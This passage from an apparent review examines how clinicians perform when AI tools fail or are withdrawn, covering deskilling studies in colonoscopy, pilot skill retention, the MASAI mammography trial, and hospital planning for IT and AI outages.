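Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction on licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full-scale simulator. Eight crews followed operating procedures by hand and with three degrees of automation. During each scenario, a valve in the plant's pressure-relief system stuck open, and the crew had to respond. More automation did not significantly affect how well the crews handled the failure, and their situation awareness rose.

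Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, for five reasons:

- The valve failed, but the software that helped crews follow the procedures did not. Better software might be expected to help a crew handle a broken valve.
- The measure of situation awareness asked crews afterwards how important various plant readings had been. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
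- The crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with higher degrees of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). To address the small sample, they added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. They also objected that the meta-analysts had accepted loose measures of situation awareness but held the nuclear study to a stricter standard.

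The extra data weaken the objection about sample size, and the missing measure of routine performance matters little to anyone mainly concerned with what happens after a failure. The criticism of the awareness measure is stronger, because knowing that breathing rate is important after surgery is different from knowing that this patient is breathing 28 times a minute. The claim that awareness rose with automation is therefore less certain than the finding that performance did not fall.

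Both tools worked as designed, so whether they failed depends on what counts as a failure. That distinction matters little to a nurse or plant operator who has to carry on without useful support. But the nuclear procedure software stopped when the valve stuck, whereas the deterioration score on the hypothetical ward stayed reassuring because of the beta blocker. The experiment is more informative about failures in which the tool stops.

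The crews also faced a stuck valve in all four of their scenarios, so it probably surprised them only the first time. Even so, Jamieson and Skraaning later reported that some crews never found the simple solution, closing a second valve, and that others were slow to use it. The task was evidently still hard enough to show differences between conditions.

The lumberjack effect has reasonable support among novices doing simulated tasks and little among professionals. Expertise may protect people, or researchers may have tested too few experts to detect the effect. The professionals studied also worked in teams or had extensive training for their particular task. A doctor covering several wards alone at night may have the expertise without the team or that training.

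### What researchers have tested on clinicians

Neither the nuclear study nor any of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested practising clinicians. Wickens and colleagues illustrate the lumberjack effect with a navigation aid for surgeons, but only as an example of what the theory predicts.

The clinical experiments on faulty drug alerts, mammogram marks and LLM diagnoses mostly measured whether people accepted a wrong output, and ended once they had given an answer. They provide evidence on whether people notice a failure, but little on how long a clinician would then take to understand the patient's condition and start the right treatment. Hospitals have to rely largely on research with students, pilots and plant operators for evidence on those later steps.

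Researchers could test all four steps directly in a simulated ward. Some teams would care for a deteriorating patient with a score that stayed wrongly low, others with a score that visibly stopped working, and others with no score at all. Researchers could record when each team first examined the patient, identified the problem and started treatment, and pause the simulation to ask what the team knew about the patient. The teams without a score would show how much delay the illness caused. The test would probably underestimate the delay in noticing, because people in a simulation expect something to go wrong.

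## Whether clinicians lose skill by using AI

Return-to-manual experiments last a few hours, but a hospital may use the same tool for years. Over that time, clinicians could become worse at the work the tool does, and trainees might never learn it. Most of the clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, and the results conflict.

### Lost skill, missing skill and wrong skill

Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's skill through lack of use. Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work. Mis-skilling is learning the AI's errors, so that the clinician repeats them even without the tool. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the three terms to the physicians Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol. It adds that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career, and that an experienced doctor may still be close to a beginner with a condition they have rarely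 seen.

Suppose four endoscopists each miss a flat polyp on a day when the AI is off. Dr Adams used to find such polyps but is out of practice. Dr Baker trained with AI and never learned to search behind the folds of the bowel. Dr Chen has seen the AI leave flat, pale patches unmarked so often that they now look normal. Dr Diaz could have found the polyp but was used to having help and did not look carefully. Dr Diaz has lost no skill and might do as well as ever if told that the next examination was a test.

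A count of missed polyps cannot distinguish these four doctors. To do that, a study has to measure more.

| Explanation | What the study has to measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced effort | Unaided performance in ordinary work and in a test that clinicians know is a test | Worse in ordinary work, normal in the test |
| Deskilling | Unaided performance in such a test before and after a period with AI, and in a similar group that never had AI | Only the group with AI gets worse |
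| Never-skilling | Unaided performance of trainees who learned with AI and without it, after the same number of cases | Those who learned with AI do worse |
| Mis-skilling | Which mistakes clinicians make unaided, and which mistakes the tool makes | The two sets grow more alike after clinicians use the tool |

All of these require testing people without the tool. An experiment that records answers while wrong advice is on the screen measures automation bias.

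### The Polish colonoscopy study

An adenoma is a growth in the bowel lining that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so hospitals use the rate to judge quality.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-detection tool in late 2021. From then on, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the tool was on. The study compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with those from the three months after. It excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre, when staff were still getting used to the tool.

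The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before they had AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, on days without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). A ratio below 1 means the endoscopists had become less likely to find an adenoma.

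This before-and-after comparison had no group of endoscopists who went without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. If the additional patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen however well the endoscopists searched. The later patients were also slightly younger, and the researchers adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from the rest. However, more of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas.

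The results on days with AI add to the doubt. In those three months, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the tool, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the autumn. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a hint that randomized trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because their comparison groups may include endoscopists whose unaided work has declined. But a change in patients would also explain why detection was low both with and without AI in those months.

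Detection fell by 12 percentage points, from 39.7%, at the centre with the highest starting rate, and by less at the two centres that started at about 22%. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility of regression to the mean, since a centre with an unusually good autumn would probably have had a more ordinary winter anyway. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. It is hard to see why AI would affect women so much more, so the gap makes it more plausible that chance or a difference in patients explains part of the fall.

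Even if AI caused the fall, deskilling in the strict sense is an unlikely mechanism. These endoscopists had decades of practice, the exposure lasted three months, and they still did nearly half of the later procedures unaided. People do not usually forget a skill they use every week. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular AI use may leave clinicians less motivated and less focused when they work without it, which describes Dr Diaz better than Dr Adams. They had no data on how long each endoscopist spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped settle the question. They called the study hypothesis-generating in a later reply to letters about it.

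### The Japanese and Norwegian studies

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists for three years at one Japanese centre that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They then kept a running total, for each group of endoscopists, of how far results were above or below an expected rate.

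Unaided detection did not decline. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was introduced got better at finding them in the rooms without it, and those who started below 25% showed no significant change. However, people often get better at a job over three years, and the study had no group that never used AI, so it cannot show whether the endoscopists would have improved more without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI and that the study left out beginners.

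*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, points out that in the Japanese data, endoscopists found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. But invasive cancers are usually easier to see than small polyps, so the difference could also mean that the two sets of patients differed despite the matching. If the letter is right, a steady adenoma detection rate could hide a decline in the detection of the most dangerous growths.

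In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing for a lasting loss of skill, because they took the AI away. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The outcome was the percentage of procedures in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

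| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after v before (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Among the experienced endoscopists, three improved and three got worse. The inexperienced group seems to have kept part of its gain, but probably only because three of its seven members, who were among those with low detection rates, did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The odds ratio, which allows for differences between endoscopists, is close to 1.

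The non-significant result does not rule out a loss of skill among experienced endoscopists. The lower end of their interval, 0.76, corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. This group also found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been averse to the software. If they paid little attention to it, they had little reason to become dependent on it.

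### Why the three studies might disagree

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | At least one adenoma | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Experience | More than 2,000 colonoscopies each | No novices | Six with more than 1,000 colonoscopies, seven with 100 to 1,000 |
| Exposure to AI | Three months | Three years | About 180 procedures each for the experienced group and 90 for the others |
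| AI during unaided testing | Still in use on other days | Still in use in other rooms | Removed |
| Unaided detection | Fell by 6 points | No decline | No significant change |

Pedersen and colleagues favour the explanation in the fourth row. The Polish endoscopists were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any decline may disappear once the tool is gone. That would fit reduced effort. But the Japanese endoscopists were also using AI for other patients, and their performance did not decline.

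The studies' different outcome measures could matter too. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that many of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny. If endoscopists become less attentive mainly to tiny growths, the Polish measure would fall but the Norwegian one, which ignores polyps under 5 mm, would not. The Polish results are compatible with this, since the number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). The Japanese study is again hard to explain this way, because it counted adenomas of all sizes and found no fall.

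Experience explains little of the difference between Poland and Norway, because the experienced Norwegians did not decline either. If using AI erodes skill, longer exposure should erode it more. But the Polish endoscopists declined even though the data include an average of only about 39 AI-assisted procedures for each of them after the familiarisation period, far fewer than the experienced Norwegians did. Performance may dip in the first months and then recover, and a three-year study would allow time for that.

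The results may also disagree less than they seem to. The Polish interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89 and the Norwegian one for experienced endoscopists from 0.76 to 1.12, so a true odds ratio of about 0.8 would fit both. From a starting rate of 28%, that would be a loss of about four points. The change in Polish patients could explain the rest of the fall there, or all of it. Together, the studies give reason to suspect that some endoscopists who use AI on some days search less well on the others, but little reason to believe that they have lost the ability. Sánchez, who reviewed only the Polish study, also concludes that it does not show a lasting loss.

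A better study would randomly assign endoscopists to a year with AI or a year without it. It would test everyone without AI at the start, at the end and some months later, and record how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each endoscopist would work both with and without AI.

### Which skills fade in pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than clinicians have. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and graded how well the pilots did the work themselves.

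The pilots' visual and manual skills had held up well. Only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and its on-screen steering guidance turned off. Yet on the way to the airport, all 16 flew that way about as accurately as with full automation, with no significant difference between the two conditions, although their speed control was somewhat rusty.

The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the navigation computer, only one completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing with no significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum safe altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Nearly all of them could still operate the old navigation equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to work out where the aircraft was and what came next.

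The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for faulty instruments and then caused three silent failures. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When the researchers blocked the airspeed sensors, as ice had done on Flight 447, 15 of the 16 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set off four or more stall warnings.

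Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, so they cannot show that the pilots' skills had declined. However, they cite a 1971 experiment that tested pilots before and after four months without flying and found the same pattern. Those pilots kept their control skills but got worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of their position. Casner and colleagues also asked their own pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Following along with the automation may therefore preserve skill, although pilots who daydream may also be weaker navigators for other reasons.

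If clinicians lose skills as pilots do, an endoscopist's ability to steer the instrument should last longer than the ability to keep track of which parts of the bowel still need inspection. A doctor who uses an LLM to suggest diagnoses would be at greater risk of losing skill, because diagnosis consists almost entirely of the kind of thinking the pilots did badly. Spotting polyps is harder to classify because it combines a trained habit of scanning, which the pilots kept, with recognising that something is abnormal.

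### Trainees

Limited evidence from colonoscopy suggests that never-skilling is a less serious danger than losing existing skill, although the opposite would be expected because trainees have no earlier skill to fall back on. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Training required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined each endoscopist's first 1,000 procedures after training, all performed without AI.

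Those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), which are flat and easy to overlook, and appeared to spend slightly longer inspecting. Orzeszko and colleagues think that trainees learned to look closely because of the constant alerts, and that even the false alarms may have helped because trainees had to check them.

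The study measured the right outcome for testing never-skilling, but it compared only three endoscopists with three others. The confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 points, reflects the number of patients (6,000) and largely leaves out the possibility that one group had better endoscopists. The trainees were not randomly assigned, their mentors varied, and the researchers had no record of the trainees' adenoma detection during training. The inexperienced Norwegians did not clearly gain or lose, which is a reason for caution about the benefit.

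*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports experiments in which novices practised diagnosing cancer from scans, some with AI and some without. Those who practised with AI did better on later unaided cases. This held even when the AI showed only where the nodule was and how likely it was to be malignant, without explaining which features mattered. The novices apparently worked out the pattern from examples paired with good answers.

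*Don't be Fooled* (2024) provides direct evidence of mis-skilling, though not from clinicians at work. In the study, 160 people made decisions with an AI that explained its advice. When the advice was correct but the explanation was wrong, they learned faulty reasoning and did the task less well afterwards. A supervisor who checks only whether a trainee's diagnosis was right would miss this kind of faulty reasoning.

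Physicians can also learn false lessons from AI. In an experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians kept believing an AI's worthless labels after seeing how the patients fared. The experiment did not then test them without the labels, so it does not show whether the false belief would have carried over into unaided work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* had 175 university students play clinicians and classify tissue samples, and found that warnings about AI error reduced how far they adopted the AI's bias.

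In a better-known experiment, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with none. According to EndoAI (2026), each group had 37 students, who answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and those given explanations saw them while answering. The experiment is therefore less relevant to skill than it may appear.

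The experiment shows that beginners are easily misled, and that bad explanations can harm them more than good ones help. But the students could see the explanations while they answered, so the result could be automation bias that would disappear once the explanations were removed. A test of the same students a month later, without AI help, could have shown whether they retained the wrong reasoning.

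### Whether some skills can safely go

Losing a skill is sometimes acceptable. Surgeons now remove most gallbladders by laparoscopy, working through small cuts with a camera, and younger surgeons have done few of the open operations that their teachers did routinely. Many surgeons accept this because laparoscopy is easier on patients. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about AI, which they compare to calculators and autopilots. They call the process skill reallocation. An endoscopist who no longer has to watch every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing more of the bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. In their view, this reallocation becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that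 people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

That condition is easier to meet for open surgery than for polyp detection. If a laparoscopic operation goes wrong, the surgeon can usually see the bleeding or scarring and call a colleague who has kept the older skill. In an AI outage, the hospital can likewise postpone a routine colonoscopy or give it to someone who works well without AI. But when the AI misses a polyp, nothing alerts anyone to call for help. Only the endoscopist can find it, using the same skill that the AI was supposed to make less necessary.

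In a made-up example, a group of patients has 100 adenomas. An endoscopist with full skill finds 75 of them without AI. When the AI marks 85, the endoscopist confirms all of those and finds 60% of the 15 left unmarked. If the endoscopist's skill fades, the number found without AI drops to 55 and the share of unmarked adenomas found drops to 20%.

| Adenomas found out of 100 | Full skill | Faded skill |
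|---|---|---|
| AI working normally (marks 85) | 94 | 88 |
| AI switched off | 75 | 55 |
| AI has silently declined (marks 50) | 80 | 60 |

While the AI works normally, the argument for letting the skill go is fairly strong. An endoscopist with faded skill finds six fewer adenomas than one with full skill, but still many more than a skilled endoscopist without AI. That loss could even be worth accepting if it freed the endoscopist to do something more valuable. If the AI's performance declines unnoticed, an endoscopist with full skill still finds more adenomas with it than without it, but one with faded skill finds 15 fewer than a skilled endoscopist without AI. On these figures, the endoscopist with faded skill falls behind the skilled one without AI once the AI marks fewer than about 69 of the 100 adenomas.

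Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, whose letter appeared beside that of van de Sande and colleagues, also worry that endoscopists who wait for the AI's marks will miss lesions it consistently detects poorly, such as sessile serrated lesions. The Polish study left these lesions out of its detection rate, so its results would not have shown whether endoscopists became worse at finding them. Budzyń and colleagues agreed in their reply that the decline could be greater for serrated lesions, which take more mental effort to recognise.

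Losing a skill is easiest to justify when clinicians can still judge the tool's output without it. A doctor who can no longer calculate an infusion rate by hand may still see that a result is ten times too high. But clinicians need to maintain that ability too. In a study by Casner and colleagues, pilots nearly always noticed that an instrument looked wrong, and many of them followed it anyway.

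## Working without the tool during an outage

During an outage, clinicians can see that the tool has stopped, but they still have to do its work. Suppose a clinic relies on an LLM to summarise patients' records, and one morning it goes down. The doctors can read the records themselves, but in the English study of simulated records, this took clinicians more than seven minutes per patient. At that rate, 20 patients would take well over two hours that the clinic hasn't planned for. The clinic may also lack information, for example if an AI scribe normally writes the notes and nobody takes any while it is down. Without an agreed procedure, one doctor may cancel appointments while another sees patients without reading their records.

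Practice can keep radiologists skilled at reading mammograms without AI, but a hospital may still have too few of them during an outage. If it has hired only as many as it needs when the AI is working, they may not get through the week's images without it.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial measured how much of radiologists' mammogram reading AI can replace. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to this double reading or to AI-supported reading.

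In the second method, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologists could see. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were about 7% of the total. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were supposed to read the image before displaying the marks.

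| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

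*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just below that limit. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so some of the extra cancers found with AI may never have caused harm.

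Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with AI. The researchers counted readings but did not time them. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues assumed 50 readings an hour and estimated that AI had saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. All the reading took place at one centre with mostly experienced radiologists, so other services might save more or less.

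### The staff needed to return to double reading

Suppose a screening service adopts the trial's method and lets its radiologist numbers fall through retirement until it has just enough for the reduced workload. In the trial, AI-supported reading took 1,155 readings per 1,000 women, and double reading took 2,075. Both figures include the meetings at which two radiologists settle difficult cases. If the AI stops working, the service needs about 1.8 times its reading capacity (2,075 ÷ 1,155) to return to double reading.

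A service that has cut its readings by 44% needs about 80% more capacity to reverse the cut. In general, after a cut of share *r*, a service needs 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) times its remaining capacity. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, AI reduced the reading workload in Denmark's screening programme by 33.5%, which gives a multiple of 1.5. A 75% cut would give a multiple of 4. The problem is smaller if the service keeps its radiologists and gives them other work, because it can call them back, although the other work then has to wait.

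Suppose the service screens 1,000 women a week, has capacity for 1,155 readings a week and loses its AI for two weeks. Its staff can do 2,310 readings in that time, but double reading for all 2,000 women would take 4,150.

| Choice | What the service can do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone some readings | Double-read 1,113 women's mammograms | 887 women wait |
| Read each mammogram once | Read all 2,000 | About one cancer fewer found than with double reading |
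| Borrow readers | Double-read all 2,000 | 1,840 readings by outside radiologists, or about 37 hours' work |

A two-week wait is short compared with the 18 months to two years between screening rounds in Sweden. It matters more for women who report a lump or another symptom, and they accounted for 15% of recalls in the AI group. The backlog may also last much longer than the outage. Once the AI is back, the 887 postponed mammograms will take about 1,020 readings. A service with 10% spare capacity would need about nine weeks to clear them, and one with no spare capacity would never catch up. Legal limits may also apply. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a US breast imaging unit that could not read screening mammograms during a cyberattack and missed the 30-day limit for giving patients their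 results.

Single reading fits within the service's capacity. The estimate of one missed cancer comes from a meta-analysis, cited by Lång and colleagues, in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Once the AI is working again, the service could also run the mammograms through it and have a second radiologist read those that score 10. In Lång and colleagues' analysis, 85% of the cancers detected in the AI group had that score. For 2,000 women, this would take about 144 more readings, or three hours. The women would have almost the same screening as in the trial, except that the first radiologist worked without the score or the marks. This looks like the best choice for a short outage, provided the radiologists are experienced enough to read alone. But the service would have to delay its all-clear letters or recall some women it had already reassured.

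Borrowing readers is harder than it looks from the 37 hours alone. Breast radiologists are scarce in many countries, and a neighbouring service that uses the same AI may be short of them at the same time. Borrowing also restores only the older standard, double reading. At the trial's detection rates, double reading would find about 10 cancers among the 2,000 women, compared with about 13 for AI-supported reading.

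Hernström and colleagues report that software failure left 342 mammograms in the trial's AI group without an analysis, and these went to standard double reading. This added only about 300 readings over 20 months, and the same radiologists were still double-reading mammograms for the other half of the women. A long failure would be much harder to handle for a service that had given up double reading.

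### What earlier computer failures did to hospitals

Hospitals have more experience with outages of electronic records than with outages of AI tools. In November 2017, the record system used by three emergency departments in one Swedish county was down for 96 hours. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms happened to be studying the departments' workload at the time, and reported on the outage in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (2019). All three departments wrote their notes on paper, but they tracked patients in different ways.

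| | Linköping | Norrköping | Motala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup for tracking patients | Shared digital list | None | Whiteboard |
| Extra staff | A doctor, a nurse and an enrolled nurse | One trainee doctor in the daytime | One doctor in the daytime, to assess new arrivals |
| Change in median length of stay | 19 minutes longer | 76 minutes longer | No significant change |
| Share of staff ratings that showed a high workload | Rose from 28.5% to 38.4% | Not measured | Rose from 22.9% to 41% |

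Norrköping has no workload ratings because the department was too busy to collect them safely. The results suggest that extra staff and even a whiteboard can help, but Motala was also a small department where staff could easily see what was going on. Wretborn and colleagues say their study cannot establish cause. Staff had known for over a month that the system would be down for part of this time, so an unexpected outage might have had worse effects. The study measured workload, crowding and admissions, not harm to patients.

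Surgery can also slow down during an outage. A study cited in the review *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* found that patients exposed to electronic record downtime spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital afterwards.

The strongest evidence of harm comes from attacks using ransomware, malicious software that locks a hospital's computers until the hospital pays. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 attacks on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021, using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. They compared the attacked hospitals with others in the same state but outside the local area. The version published in 2026 (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients*, 2026) reports that the number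 of patients treated fell by 17% to 24% in the first week. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38%. Straw and colleagues cite the researchers' estimate that the attacks caused 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 was shorter and did less measurable damage. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals in England's National Health Service admitted about 6% fewer patients a day during the attack. It found no difference in mortality, but the attack was stopped within 24 hours.

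Attacks also affect hospitals whose computers still work. In May 2021, ransomware disrupted four San Diego hospitals for four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) reports that daily visits at two neighbouring emergency departments rose by 15% and ambulance arrivals by 35%. The median wait for a treatment space rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without seeing a clinician rose from 158 to 360. Suspected strokes rose from 59 to 103, yet these patients waited no longer for a brain scan, apparently because the departments prioritised their most urgent work.

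It is less clear whether patients at neighbouring hospitals die as a result. McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths among patients admitted to these hospitals. But Straw and colleagues cite a study of hospitals near one that was attacked, where the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40% to 4.5%. Harm to such a small group might not show up in an average over all admissions, but chance could also explain much of the fall, since the study covers only one attack.

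On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and someone had to repair each machine by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, tested from outside whether hospitals' internet services responded. They detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 directly concerned patients, including access to records and scans and fetal monitoring. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than 48. These figures do not show whether any patients were harmed.

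### What carries over to AI

The ransomware deaths are a poor estimate of the harm an AI outage would cause, because the attacked hospitals could lose test results, scans, drug records and sometimes telephones. Staff who lose only a sepsis score can still look up a patient's blood tests. An AI outage would be more like these attacks if the record system failed too, which is plausible because many AI tools run inside it. Tully and colleagues think the CrowdStrike failure probably cut some doctors off from decision support as well as from patients' records.

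The evidence on workload and crowding applies more directly, since patients wait longer when staff work more slowly, whatever the reason. How much it applies depends on what the AI had been doing. Radiologists who lose a tool that gave them a second opinion can carry on at about their usual speed, but a hospital that had replaced a second radiologist with the tool is short of staff from the first day. That hospital could be worse off than the Swedish emergency departments, which lost a record system but still had the staff who used it.

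Hospitals may also have less control over the repair. The Swedish record system failed because its servers could not handle the new version, a problem the region could investigate itself. When an LLM runs in another company's data centre, the hospital can only wait or switch to something else.

### Why a second supplier may fail too

A contract with a second AI company offers limited protection against outages, because both companies' services can fail at the same time. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reported problems on the morning of 3 September 2026, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Anthropic reported errors at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, the other two had reported problems by 7:45, and all three services had recovered by 10:05. ITPro does not report any harm to patients.

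The three companies compete but are not fully independent. SpaceX said that an outage at its Memphis data centre had affected xAI's chatbot Grok, and apologised to the other companies that use its computers. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all of one SpaceX data centre's capacity, although it also uses other companies' facilities. Some observers suggested that people who could not use Grok or Claude then moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI attributed its own problem to a "routing error" that began at about 7:43, so the timing may have been partly a coincidence.

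A backup supplier is much less useful if its outages overlap with the first supplier's. Two suppliers that are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, will be down together for less than one hour a year if their outages are unrelated. If half of the first supplier's outages also affect the second, they will be down together for about 44 hours. A hospital needs to ask both companies which data centres they use, and whether the second would have enough capacity if all the first one's customers switched to it at once. Both tools may also depend on the hospital's own network and record system. A second supplier can still be worth having for failures that affect only the first, but the hospital also needs a way of working that requires neither.

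### What a downtime plan has to settle

Wretborn and colleagues recommend that hospitals have an explicit plan for losing the record system, which may include extra staff and a simple digital backup. As a last resort, they advise paper records and a whiteboard, with written instructions that all staff know. An AI tool needs a plan of the same kind. For the hypothetical screening service, it might look like this:

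| Decision | What the plan might say |
|---|---|
| Who declares the failure | The senior radiologist on duty, if the AI has returned no scores for an hour |
| Which work stops | All-clear letters to women without symptoms |
| Which unaided method replaces the tool | An experienced radiologist reads each mammogram once, starting with women who have symptoms |
| What staff recheck afterwards | The AI scores every mammogram from the outage, and a second radiologist reads those that score 10 |
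| When the tool returns | After it gives the expected scores on a set of old mammograms and copes with a normal day's volume |

The plan also needs a time limit, because the service cannot delay the letters indefinitely. After two weeks, for instance, it might bring in outside radiologists and return to double reading.

Declaring a failure is harder when the tool works only some of the time. The Swedish record system worked on and off for about 12 hours between its planned shutdown and its breakdown. If a sepsis score did that, then even after the failure was announced, a nurse could not tell whether a patient had no alert because he was well or because the software had not assessed him. The person who declares the failure should therefore be able to switch the tool off for everyone, and should decide at set intervals whether it stays off. Similarly, a San Diego hospital that was turning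 ambulances away normally had to reconsider every two hours.

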